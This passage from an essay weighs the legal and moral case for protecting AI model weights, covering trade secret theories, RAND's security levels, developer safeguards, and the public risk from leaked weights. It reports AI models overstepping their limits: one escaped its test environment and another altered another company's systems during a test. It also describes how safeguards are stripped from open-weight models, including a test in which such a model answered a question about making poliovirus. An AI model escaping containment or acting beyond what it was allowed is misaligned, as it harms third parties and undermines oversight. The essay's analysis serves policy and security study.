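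This brings Bone close to Kinsella in practice, but Kinsella thinks nobody can own information, so no evidence of useful effects would change his mind. Bone asks what separate purpose trade secret law serves, so a defender could answer him by showing that its extra rules do some good or follow from a moral principle people already accept.

### Lemley and the incentive to share

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, defends trade secrets as a form of intellectual property that, like patents, gives people a reason to invent things. He also makes the more surprising claim that trade secret law encourages disclosure. He argues that a company that can sue people who steal its secrets can more safely share them with employees, partners and possible buyers, and has less need for physical and contractual barriers.

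Lemley asks why a law meant to reduce secrecy would protect only secrets. He answers that some inventions can't be hidden. Anyone who sees a paper clip knows how to make one, so the public gains nothing by encouraging its inventor to share it. Other inventions, such as a method of making a chemical, can stay hidden inside a factory, and without legal help their owners might hide them too well. Protecting only secrets limits the law to this second group and leaves competitors free to copy other inventions unless they are patented.

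Weights are like the chemical process, because customers can use a model without seeing them. Trade secret law encourages some disclosure. It might make Mistral more willing to send a model to customers to run on their own machines, or make a developer more willing to let an outside laboratory study its weights. But unlike a patent, which requires an inventor to publish how the invention works, it doesn't lead a developer to tell the public anything.

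Trade secret law affects whether a model gets trained only if leaks would be very likely without it, or if the model would barely be worth training. Suppose a model costs $400 million to train and will earn $1 billion if its weights stay secret, but only $100 million if they leak. If the chance of a leak is q, the developer expects to earn $1 billion − q × $900 million, which exceeds the training cost as long as q is below about 67%. If the law reduced q from 10% to 5%, the expected profit would rise from $510 million to $555 million, but the developer would have trained the model in either case.

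Across many developers and models, some decisions will be that close, so Lemley's argument has some force. It can also explain why the patient rival should be liable. If thieves could sell weights through a broker to buyers who faced no risk, they would have richer customers and more reason to steal. This answers Bone without relying on the rival having broken a promise.

But the argument supports a rule for the sake of everyone who benefits from new inventions, and doesn't by itself show that the rival wrongs the developer. One could argue that a developer has a claim once a reasonable law grants it one. A driver who ignores a red light wrongs the person whose turn it was, although nobody had a natural right to go first at that junction. Libertarians will reply that the roads have an owner who can set the rules, while the rival's computers belong to the rival. People who think legislatures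 may shape property rights for the common good can accept the comparison.

Lemley's reason for protecting weights no longer applies once a leak has made them generally known, so it does not cover someone who downloads them afterwards. He warns that judges who focus on a defendant's bad behaviour are tempted to overlook whether there was still a secret, and he thinks that protecting public information would reduce the spread of useful knowledge. To stop the downloader, the developer would need another intellectual property right, such as copyright, and a separate argument for it.

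### Hettinger and Paine on secrets and persons

Some philosophers have asked whether the law protects a claim that people would have without it. In 1989 Edwin Hettinger argued that intellectual property is hard to justify because many people can possess and use the same idea at once. He presumed that ideas should flow freely, and thought that only the benefits of encouraging people to produce and share them could justify restricting them. Trade secrets did badly on this test because they encourage companies to hide what they know, make it harder for employees to change jobs and can stifle competition. He suggested abolishing most of them and relying more on patents.

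Lynn Sharp Paine rejected his starting point in 1991, arguing that each person has a right to decide whether to disclose her ideas. Nobody is entitled to read a stranger's diary just because the owner would still have it afterward. People would lose much of their privacy and individuality if others could demand their thoughts, and they couldn't form close relationships if telling one person something meant telling everyone. She concluded that the burden of justification is on those who want to treat an undisclosed idea as common property.

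Paine's argument doesn't assume that information can be owned, and it also applies to people who made no promise. If Ann tells Ben something in confidence, she should be able to trust that third parties who find out will respect the confidence too. She also doesn't give up her idea if someone tricks her into revealing it or steals the paper she wrote it on. This fits the case of the hacked photographs from the previous section. The man who downloads them wrongs the woman because she never chose to show them to him, however many other people have looked.

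This argument against the contract-only account comes closest to explaining, without treating weights as property, why the downloader acts wrongly. When weights leak, the developer hasn't decided to publish them. If only the developer's decision can release a secret to everyone, a downloader who knows about the leak ignores the developer's choice just as the hacker did.

However, the argument is much stronger for diaries than for weights, because weights aren't anybody's thoughts. A person who runs a leaked model doesn't learn what its engineers believe or fear, and no engineer has to live differently because strangers can use it. Paine's reasoning about individuality also hardly applies to a company with thousands of employees.

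Paine anticipated part of this objection. In her example, three entrepreneurs want to expand a successful cookie business. They show their recipe to an investor, who decides he can make more by selling it to a multinational food company. The multinational then makes the same cookies for less, and the entrepreneurs probably go out of business. So a company's secrets can matter a great deal to the people behind it, and protecting those secrets doesn't always help the strong against the weak. Paine also thought that without legal protection, employers would hire relatives and friends they already trusted, which would shut out people without connections.

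A supporter of the contract-only account can answer that the entrepreneurs should have made the investor sign an agreement, but that would help them only against the investor, and the multinational has the money and the recipe. The cookie example is good evidence that people who share secrets in confidence need protection against those who buy the secrets as well as those who betray them. It is much weaker evidence for protection against a home baker who finds the recipe in a newspaper after the multinational has published it. He isn't competing with the entrepreneurs, and stopping him wouldn't make the recipe confidential again.

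Hettinger's objections about employees and competition are also weaker for weights than for training methods, since engineers don't carry weights in their heads and rivals are free to train their own models. Someone who accepted his presumption against restricting ideas could therefore support protecting weights but not training methods.

### Holmes and the betrayed confidence

Judges argued about the basis of trade secret law long before Paine and Hettinger did. Nineteenth-century courts often called secrets property. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dupont v Masland* (1917), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes started from the relationship between the parties instead. Walter Masland had learned secret processes while working for the DuPont company, which sued to stop him from using or disclosing them. Holmes wrote that the word "property" was "an unanalyzed expression of certain secondary consequences"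 of the more basic fact that the law requires some good faith. Even if Masland disputed that the processes were DuPont's property, he couldn't deny that the company had trusted him with them.

On this view, people say that a developer owns the weights because it has claims against the employee and others who act in bad faith. Those claims don't depend on ownership. A libertarian could find much to like in this, since it explains the employee's duty without giving anyone property in information. It also avoids the title-transfer theory's awkward result that an employee who pays the agreed sum has done all her contract requires.

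Holmes's starting point doesn't explain the hacker's duty very well. The developer never trusted him, so he can't have betrayed its confidence. Richard Epstein, a law professor who defends strong property rights, raises this as a general objection to theories that base trade secret protection on a relationship between two parties. A follower of Holmes has to say that good faith also forbids breaking in or spying, which is plausible but no longer has much to do with confidence.

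The duty of good faith extends naturally to recipients who know a secret was leaked. A firm that buys weights it knows an employee leaked is taking advantage of her betrayal, even if it never encouraged her. Most people would think less of a competitor that did this, and judges can reasonably hold firms that do business with each other to that standard. But if everyone had a duty not to benefit from a broken confidence, newspaper readers would violate it every day by reading stories based on leaks. The duty can sensibly end when the secret becomes public knowledge, because people who use it after that can't make the betrayal more profitable for the person who committed it, though they may encourage future betrayals.

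### Epstein's property in secrets

Epstein rejects the contract-only account and would put property first, although Brubaker (1999), in *Taking too many liberties?*, calls him one of the most important libertarian theorists in the United States. Epstein (2004), in *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets Under the Takings Clause*, argues that people exaggerate the differences between intellectual property and tangible things. The comparison in Bunner's case of a knowing publisher to a buyer of stolen goods came partly from an article Epstein published in 2000.

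Epstein's method is also quite different from Kinsella's. In *The Basic Structure of Intellectual Property Law*, Epstein (2016) compares the harm of leaving a resource unowned with the harm of letting someone own it, and looks for the arrangement of rights that minimizes the total loss. When nobody can own land, people fight over it and don't plant crops. The owner of a river, however, could block boats or demand a ruinous toll, which economists call a holdout problem. So law generally makes land private and keeps rivers open. By the same comparison, Epstein would leave abstract ideas free for everyone, because if a modern Pythagoras could charge for each use of his theorem, mathematicians would spend much of their time paying and collecting tiny fees.

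Weights look more like land than like a river on this test. They require a large investment, and a developer that keeps its weights to itself hardly blocks others, who can use the same mathematics to train their own models. That is a serious argument for exclusive rights, and it doesn't depend on treating information as something people can physically fight over. Kinsella would reject the method, because he thinks a person's rights over their own computer shouldn't depend on which rule produces the most investment. He also sees a tension between Epstein's work on government takings and Epstein's support for intellectual property. He wrote to Epstein about it in March 2026 and got no answer, according to C4SIF's *Email to Richard Epstein Tension Between Takings Framework and IP Views* (2026).

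Whether trade secrets are property matters most when a government seeks to use or disclose them. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to rules on how a federal agency could use and disclose its health and safety data. The U.S. Supreme Court held that where state law treats such data as a trade secret, the Constitution's ban on taking property without compensation protects it. An AI developer could try the same argument against a law that required it to publish its safety tests. In *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, Kapczynski (2022) argues that the shift from treating trade secrecy as a matter of fair competition to treating it as intellectual property has put trade secret law on a "collision course" with democracy.

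Calling secrets property may also have widened the criminal law. Moohr, in *The Problematic Role of Criminal Law in Regulating Use of Information*, argues that because Congress adopted the property view in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, more information qualifies as secret and more conduct is criminal. The American Law Institute found that the dispute over whether secrets are property had made little practical difference to civil cases, because courts require both a secret and some misconduct whichever theory they prefer. This finding doesn't contradict Moohr, who is mainly concerned with crimes.

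Epstein's view does not reach the late downloader. Ann's watch remains hers however many people handle it, but in *Monsanto* the Court said that an owner who loses control of secret data also loses the property interest in it. The leak therefore destroys the developer's property rather than transferring it. The late downloader is like a neighbour who gains a view of the sea when an arsonist burns down Ann's house. The neighbour owes her nothing, although the arsonist owes her for the house. Epstein's comparison of investment and holdouts could still justify giving developers a further right that survives publication, as copyright does, but that would be an argument for changing trade secret law.

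A leak destroys a trade secret gradually, though. When the first ten people download leaked weights, the developer may still be able to contain the leak. If those people know where the file came from and upload it again, they help destroy the secret and can be held responsible under both the statute and Epstein's theory. By the hundred-thousandth download, no secret is left. The California judges couldn't tell how far DeCSS had already spread when Bunner posted it, and a developer that sued one person over a torrent would often face the same problem.

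## Whether security is the only real protection

Once a hundred thousand people have downloaded a leaked model, the developer can do little to enforce its rights. Arguments about those rights can then seem irrelevant, and security can seem like the only real protection for weights. This view could be practical or moral. The practical claim is that only security keeps weights from spreading. The moral claim is that only security entitles a developer to exclude other people, so anyone who gets past it may keep the weights.

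A person can accept the practical claim and reject the moral one. Holding on to an umbrella in a busy café may be the only way to keep it, but someone who walks off with one left there is still a thief. Evidence about hackers can therefore support the practical claim, but the moral claim needs a separate argument.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts for the study, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. Some of the attacks exploit software flaws or stolen passwords, while others depend on bribery, a careless supplier or physical entry to a building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against AI companies.

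The experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, and RAND described five levels of security to match:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of a kind that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year.
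- Level 5 should stop most of the few operations to which the most capable countries give top priority.

RAND is more cautious about level 5, where it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. In 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet reach that level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's model system has two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Spending more in one area doesn't make up for neglecting another. Better encryption, for example, doesn't help if somebody bribes the engineer who holds the key.

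The experts largely agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore more useful for deciding which precautions belong together than for measuring risk. RAND suspects it may have underestimated the danger, because victims of the most advanced attacks often take years to notice them and rarely tell the public.

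### How well developers guard weights now

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary published after the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3. This is one commentator's judgement, and outsiders can't easily check it because the companies keep many details of their defences private.

Anthropic has published more about its security than most AI developers. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger safeguards, which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. Anthropic's safety levels and RAND's security levels are separate scales, although both have a level 3. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic said it had designed its security to protect weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as cybercriminals and corporate spies. It excluded both state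 attackers with new methods and "sophisticated insiders", because stopping them would take security "beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

That second exclusion matters for the practical claim because the employee in the invented leak, who copies weights she is allowed to work with, may well be a sophisticated insider in this sense. A developer has its clearest contractual claim against her, but she is also one of the people its security is least able to stop.

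Anthropic repeated the exclusions in its next report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to that document, the company says that no leading AI developer can yet keep out the most capable state attackers, and it expects doing so to get harder. Developers are adding data centres run by providers whose security varies, and better AI models help attackers faster than defenders can adapt. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also make a model harder to exploit through its ordinary service, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

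Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its narrower goal. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a promise to keep out corporate spies must cover those who work for Google, Microsoft or Amazon. All three run Claude in their own clouds, so some of their staff work near the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic's protection against these companies presumably depends partly on contracts and on the companies' wish to keep their customers.

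Few developers have planned to keep out the most capable states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to keep them out, though the paper predates Anthropic's 2026 policy changes. Google DeepMind planned for at most RAND's security level 4, and only for a model that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic now aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that networks cut off from the internet would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap also says AI might be able to automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. If that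 happens, the models most worth stealing could exist before the improvements are finished.

All this shows that security is imperfect, but not that it is the only thing keeping weights secret. If it were, engineers who can get past it would probably leak weights fairly often. RAND counted one case, or arguably two, of someone irreversibly leaking one of the best models of its time, citing news reports about LLaMA and Miqu. Miqu's leaker worked for a company that already had the file, and LLaMA's may have been one of the researchers Meta gave the model to. Most people with this kind of access have apparently not leaked anything. Many presumably keep their promises because they think they should, and others because they like their jobs or fear prison.

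That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a spy who copies weights for a government has no reason to post them online, so undetected thefts could be common. Such thefts by states would suggest that security has failed, but not that promises and laws have no effect on everyone else. The practical claim that only security protects weights is too strong for employees and domestic rivals, though much more plausible for foreign intelligence agencies.

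### What particular safeguards can do

The simplest safeguard is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought a developer couldn't secure its weights unless it limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A compromise is software that lets researchers run and study a model without being able to copy the file. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. This makes it harder for one person to steal them, but it can fail if two people work together or the approver doesn't look closely.

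Developers can also limit how fast data leaves their systems. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. Copying them over the network would take about 33 minutes at 1,000 megabytes a second, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives the developer a much better chance of noticing. Customers could still get answers at the lower speed, because a megabyte holds more than 100,000 words of text. A busy service needs a higher limit, though, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether a limit could be low enough to stop a thief without interfering with legitimate work. A limit on network traffic also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

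Encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read. This would be particularly useful to a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use with large models. It can't protect weights from someone the developer has authorised to take them out, and it depends on the hardware having no serious flaws.

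A watermark identifies a copy but doesn't stop anyone from using it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions watermarks and similar techniques as ways for researchers to study how models spread. Suppose a developer supplies a model to 40 customers, with a different mark in each copy. If a copy turns up online and the mark has survived, the developer knows which customer to ask about it. If that customer agreed in its contract to pay for leaks, the mark could be worth millions, but otherwise the developer learns only which customer to stop supplying. So a watermark is a security measure that is useful mainly for helping the developer enforce a claim.

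A developer that alone holds its weights can cut people off from the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use its models for other purposes. They had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. If they had copied the weights at the start of those two weeks, Anthropic's quick response would have made no difference.

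Security protects weights better than it protects a developer's other secrets. In July 2026, RAND published a similar study of algorithmic insights, meaning what a company has learned about building and training models. RAND concluded that these insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread throughout an organisation.

### What guards and locks rest on

Security depends on rights the developer already has under property or contract, so the moral claim is wrong to treat security as the source of those rights. A guard may push an intruder out of a data centre because the developer owns or rents the building. He would be committing assault if he stood in a public street and pushed away people who might find out something about the model. A developer may put a lock on its own door but not on a rival's, and it can make an engineer wait for a colleague's approval because she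 agreed to follow the company's rules when she took the job.

The moral claim also has consequences that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose the hacker in the invented leak copies the weights to a disk and guards it far better than the developer guarded its servers. If good security created the entitlement, he would have a stronger right to exclude people than the company that trained the model. Burglary would be wrong only when it failed, and a stranger would do nothing wrong by walking into Ann's house if she forgot to lock the front door.

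Supporters of the contract-only account should reject the moral claim too, because on their view hacking is trespass however weak the password is. They can say that a developer is free to hide its weights, but that strangers do not violate its rights merely by having them. Similarly, a chess player may keep a surprise opening to herself, but an opponent who works it out or hears about it from a spectator does her no wrong. On this view, security matters so much against strangers because the developer has nothing else to rely on, not because security gives it rights.

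That is a consistent position, but statistics about hacking can't support it. If every AI company had perfect security, a stranger who somehow obtained the weights would have the same duties as before. Whether he has any depends on the earlier arguments about owning information and betrayed confidences.

The position also restricts what a developer may do after a leak. The developer can improve its own security, but it can't break into the downloader's computer to delete the file, because the downloader owns the computer and, on the contract-only account, has wronged nobody. If the developer owned the weights, it could at least claim to be protecting its property, although a court might still object to its methods.

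### Losing a bitcoin

Security seems to be the only protection Bitcoin holders have, because anyone who has a coin's key can spend the coin, however they learned the key. In Kinsella's story, someone guesses a key and takes another person's coin. The person who lost it begs Kinsella to return it by altering the ledger, the shared record of who holds each coin. Kinsella refuses, because nobody would trust a ledger that he was willing to change, and tells the person that they knew the risks when they joined.

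Kinsella's remark about knowing the risks doesn't carry over to weights. People who buy bitcoin join a system in which whoever has the key controls the coin, and they arguably accept that rule. A developer that keeps weights on its own servers has told everyone else to keep out, and hasn't agreed that the file belongs to whoever manages to copy it. Kinsella needs his more general argument, that nobody can own information, to reach the same conclusion about weights.

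*Yes, You Should Own Bitcoin* takes the opposite view. It considers how a society with private courts might recognise ownership of bitcoin, and admits that punishing theft would be difficult. If people can own a coin, someone who guesses its key gains the power to spend it but not the right, like a burglar who guesses the combination of a safe.

Neither side in this dispute accepts the moral claim that a person's right to a coin depends on how well they secure it. Kinsella thinks nobody owns the coin, however carefully they guard the key. His opponents think the owner still owns it after the key gets out.

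A bitcoin user who has lost a coin has one practical advantage over a developer that has lost its weights, because the people who run a digital currency can agree to change the ledger. In 2016 a hacker took roughly $50 million worth of ether, a currency similar to bitcoin, from an investment fund called the DAO. Most of the people running the Ethereum network agreed to rewrite the ledger so that investors could get their money back. A minority objected that whatever the code allowed was permitted, and kept using the old ledger. The recovery worked without better security or a court because a coin is useful only if other people recognise it. A copy of a model works on a private computer without that recognition.

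### The cost of doing without the law

DuPont could have hidden its unfinished methanol plant from the photographers who flew over it by building a roof over the whole site. The appeals court thought it would be absurd to require this, since the company would have had to spend an enormous sum to prevent what the judges called "a school boy's trick".

In *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (1991), David Friedman, William Landes and Richard Posner argued that trade secret law is most useful where companies would find it expensive to protect themselves. If a company builds a wall, a spy buys a ladder, and the company builds a higher wall, both have spent money without producing anything that people want. A rule that makes the spy pay damages can be much cheaper. This saving is in addition to the information sharing that Lemley thinks the law encourages.

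They argue that a developer that can rely on the law needs less security to be equally safe, not that security is useless or that the law can replace it. The developer still can't stop spending on security altogether, because courts expect it to take reasonable steps to guard its secrets.

The potential savings are large for weights, and many of them would be in staff time rather than security spending. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures at levels 4 and 5 that would make it harder for staff to work productively and collaborate. Anthropic has been running real workloads in its prototype to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity. Research would slow, for example, if a researcher had to wait two days for permission to run an experiment that used to take an hour to start.

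Friedman is a well-known libertarian, so supporters of extensive government aren't the only people who make this argument. But Kinsella could reply that even if a law would save people money, it doesn't follow that anyone has a moral duty to do what it requires. If the law required people to look at the pavement whenever they passed a house, householders could spend less on curtains, but that wouldn't show that a person who glances through a window wrongs the people inside.

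The curtain example is a fair objection to counting only one side's burden. A rule about windows would burden everyone who walks down the street and save each household very little. A rule against buying stolen weights would save developers a great deal and burden rivals little, since they could still train their own models. An economist can therefore support the rule about weights and reject the one about windows, though Kinsella would not let rights depend on such comparisons.

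A more practical reply is that claims for breach of contract and trespass already provide many of the savings on security. For weights, trade secret law adds to those savings mainly by letting the owner sue a company that knowingly buys leaked or stolen copies. The added savings could still be substantial, since such companies are more likely than hackers to have the money to pay damages.

### A security budget against rivals and against states

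An example with invented figures shows how much a developer might save. Suppose a theft would cost it $4 billion, and the only likely thieves are rival companies and people working for them. Security has diminishing returns, with each doubling of the budget halving the chance of a theft. The chance is 10% at $100 million, 5% at $200 million and 2.5% at $400 million, or 10/s for a budget of s million dollars.

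The developer wants to keep the sum of its security budget and its expected loss as low as possible. In millions of dollars, that sum is:

s + (10/s) × 4,000 = s + 40,000/s

If the developer spends $100 million on security, the expected loss is 10% of $4 billion, so the total cost is $500 million. If it spends $400 million, the total is also $500 million. The total is lowest, at $400 million, when the developer spends $200 million and accepts an expected loss of $200 million.

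Now suppose the developer can sue. Half of the rivals who would have stolen the weights decide against it, which reduces the chance of theft to 5/s. When a theft happens, the developer recovers half its loss on average, leaving a net loss of $2 billion. Ignoring legal fees, its total cost is now s + 10,000/s. The best security budget falls by half, to $100 million, and the chance of theft is still 5%.

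A foreign intelligence service is better at stealing, so suppose the chance of a theft is 40/s. Lawsuits don't deter it, and no court can make it pay damages. So with or without trade secret law, the developer's cost is s + 160,000/s, which is lowest when it spends $400 million on security.

Most leading developers probably have to worry about both kinds of thief. For small chances it is accurate enough to add the two together, which gives these results:

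| Likely thieves | Can the developer sue? | Best security budget | Chance of theft | Expected loss after compensation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | No | $200 million | 5% | $200 million | $400 million |
| Rivals | Yes | $100 million | 5% | $100 million | $200 million |
| A foreign state | Makes no difference | $400 million | 10% | $400 million | $800 million |
| Rivals and a foreign state | No | $447 million | 11.2% | $447 million | $894 million |
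| Rivals and a foreign state | Rivals only | $412 million | 10.9% | $412 million | $825 million |

When rivals are the only danger, being able to sue saves the developer $100 million on security and $200 million overall. When the developer also faces a foreign state, being able to sue saves only about $35 million on security and $70 million overall. The law still deters the same share of rivals, but the developer needs expensive defences against the state anyway, and those defences also keep out most of the rivals whom the law would have deterred.

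The example assumes that extra spending substantially improves protection against a state. If RAND's most pessimistic experts are right, it barely helps against the most capable states. A developer that believed this would have no commercial reason to spend more to keep them out, so it would budget only for rivals. The law would again save it $100 million on security, but such a state could take the weights whenever it liked. Anthropic's decision to leave the most capable state attackers out of its security targets for now looks somewhat like this, although the company is also trying to raise its defences.

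Even states are sometimes partly within the law's reach. A government that steals weights may pass them to domestic companies, some of which want to sell abroad, buy foreign chips or use foreign banks. In 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese firms with ties to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. Such sanctions can make stolen weights less profitable for a company with international business. They do little to discourage an intelligence service that wants to run the model secretly in its own data centre.

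## Dangerous weights and duties to people other than the developer

On the contract-only account, the downloader in the invented leak doesn't wrong the developer by copying the weights. But if the model could help somebody start an epidemic or shut down a hospital, the people who would suffer may have a complaint against whoever spread the weights. That complaint concerns their own bodies and property, so it doesn't depend on who owns the weights.

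If a man fires a rifle into a crowd and misses, people in the crowd are entitled to stop him before he fires again, even though he has injured nobody. Most libertarians accept this because he is exposing the crowd to serious danger without its consent. Someone who spreads dangerous weights might wrong the public in the same way, though the danger is harder to measure and depends on what strangers decide to do.

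### How much risk violates a right

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked where a believer in natural rights could draw the line between risks that violate other people's rights and risks that don't. Counting every risk as a violation would forbid anyone to drive a car or light a fire, while counting none would leave the rifleman free to carry on until he hit someone.

One answer is to multiply the chance of a harm by its size and forbid any act for which the result is too large. Nozick objected that the natural-rights tradition counts even the theft of a penny as a violation, so it has no minimum harm to use as the limit. A one-penny limit would be far too strict. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is an expected harm of one penny, and a neighbour who drives past every day for a year may well exceed that. Nozick found it hard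 to imagine a principled way to draw the line.

Weights make the problem worse because they spread a small risk over many people. Suppose a leak gives the public a model nine months before any developer publishes one as capable, and those nine months add a 1-in-10,000 chance that somebody uses it to kill a million people. That is 100 deaths on average, but in a country of 300 million, each person's chance of dying rises by only one in 3 million, roughly the risk of driving a few dozen miles.

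If only individuals have rights, and a one-in-3-million risk is too small to violate anyone's, the leaker has violated no rights, even though the leak kills 100 people on average. A libertarian can avoid this conclusion by adding up the risks to everyone, but that looks more like weighing total harm than respecting each person's rights. A better reply is that the size of a risk isn't all that matters. We tolerate small risks from other people's driving because nearly everyone benefits from being allowed to drive, whereas most people gain little from a leak. But this reply means that the benefits of spreading weights have to count too.

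Nozick considered three ways of treating a risky act. A society could ban it, allow it if the person compensates anyone who is harmed, or allow it if the person compensates everyone put at risk. An employee with $2 million can't compensate the victims of an attack that kills a million people. Compensating all 300 million people she puts at risk in advance would cost $1 billion, or about $3.33 each, based on 100 expected deaths at $10 million each. She can't pay that either, so a ban is the only option left. Nozick also thought people would fear some acts even if they were sure of compensation, and he counted that fear as a reason to ban those acts.

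### Attacks that other people choose to carry out

Leaked weights harm people only if somebody misuses them. Nozick discussed a principle under which nobody may forbid an act that is harmless unless somebody then decides to do wrong. He noticed that it would protect a person who published the plans of banks' alarm systems. He thought the clearest candidates for a ban were acts whose only possible purpose is to help wrongdoers, but he left open whether even those should be banned. Rothbard's view that incitement shouldn't be a crime would also protect someone who leaks weights.

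Someone's later choice to do harm does not always seem to excuse the person who made the harm possible. Someone who leaves a crate of grenades in a playground wrongs the children there, even though another person has to pull the pin. But a shop that sells kitchen knives does not wrong its customers' neighbours, even though a few customers may stab somebody. One wrongdoer can do far more damage with a grenade than with a knife, and bystanders have less chance of defending themselves.

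Most models are more like the knives. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be closer to the grenades, except that millions of people would also use it for homework and programming. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told an open Chinese model, whose safeguards someone had removed, that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The test shows that the safeguards were gone but not how much the model would help an attacker, because the answer may have been wrong and making a virus also takes equipment and skill.

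### What the leaker, the host and the user each add

In 2024 the NTIA proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that already posed by closed models, published weights, and other technologies such as search engines. The agency warned that it isn't wise to release an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release may come too late.

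The leaker usually adds the most risk. A developer that keeps its weights secret can filter out dangerous requests. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that anyone who has the weights can switch off such filters and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. People have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled in this way. Selling the file to one government gives fewer people access than posting it online, though those people may be more capable. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a state that stole weights would be unlikely to publish them, because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations.

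How much risk a host adds depends on when it posts the file. The first site to carry it may add nearly as much risk as the leaker, but a site that posts it after it has been on BitTorrent for a month mainly helps people who wouldn't have used a torrent. A host can't be expected to guard against a danger it has no reason to suspect, but once somebody has shown it good evidence that a file could help with a mass killing, it has much less excuse for leaving the file up.

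An ordinary user who runs the leaked model to draft emails adds almost no risk. He may add more if he lets it act on the internet unsupervised, since models sometimes do things their users didn't ask for. MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's system. A user who removes the safeguards and publishes the result saves attackers that work, so the public has much the same complaint against him as against the leaker. If he removes them to study the model on his own machine, the public has little to complain about unless he guards the copy badly.

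### The same weights from the developer

A developer that publishes dangerous weights imposes the same risk as a leaker would, because a weight file works the same way on an attacker's computer whether the developer published it or an employee stole it. In 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy reports that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and argues that this plan did not justify testing that version less thoroughly.

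A leak can still be more dangerous than a planned release, because a developer that intends to publish can prepare. It can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe a method for filtering out biological threats that took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that its own filtering didn't work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer can also release a model in stages and watch for problems. A company that never meant to publish may have skipped these precautions because it expected to be able to step in later. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, since people were downloading that model more than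 3 million times a month.

These differences are in preparation rather than ownership. The theft gives the developer its own complaint against the employee or the hacker, but it doesn't add to the public's complaint. Anyone who condemns a leak because it might help terrorists, yet would applaud the developer for publishing the same file, needs some other reason to judge the two differently. On the contract-only account, a developer could wrong the public by publishing weights it made itself, while a stranger who copies them without permission and keeps them safe wrongs nobody.

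### What the benefits of openness can justify

Open weights also do a lot of good. Özcan and colleagues credit them with breakthrough research and wider access to powerful tools. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier without asking a developer's permission. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools widely, which matters if attackers will have AI anyway.

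Openness can also stop a few companies and officials from controlling who may use AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could download and run it themselves. The US government later reversed the order. Nobody could have switched off weights that people already had on their own machines, which is the best argument for open release but also the main argument against it.

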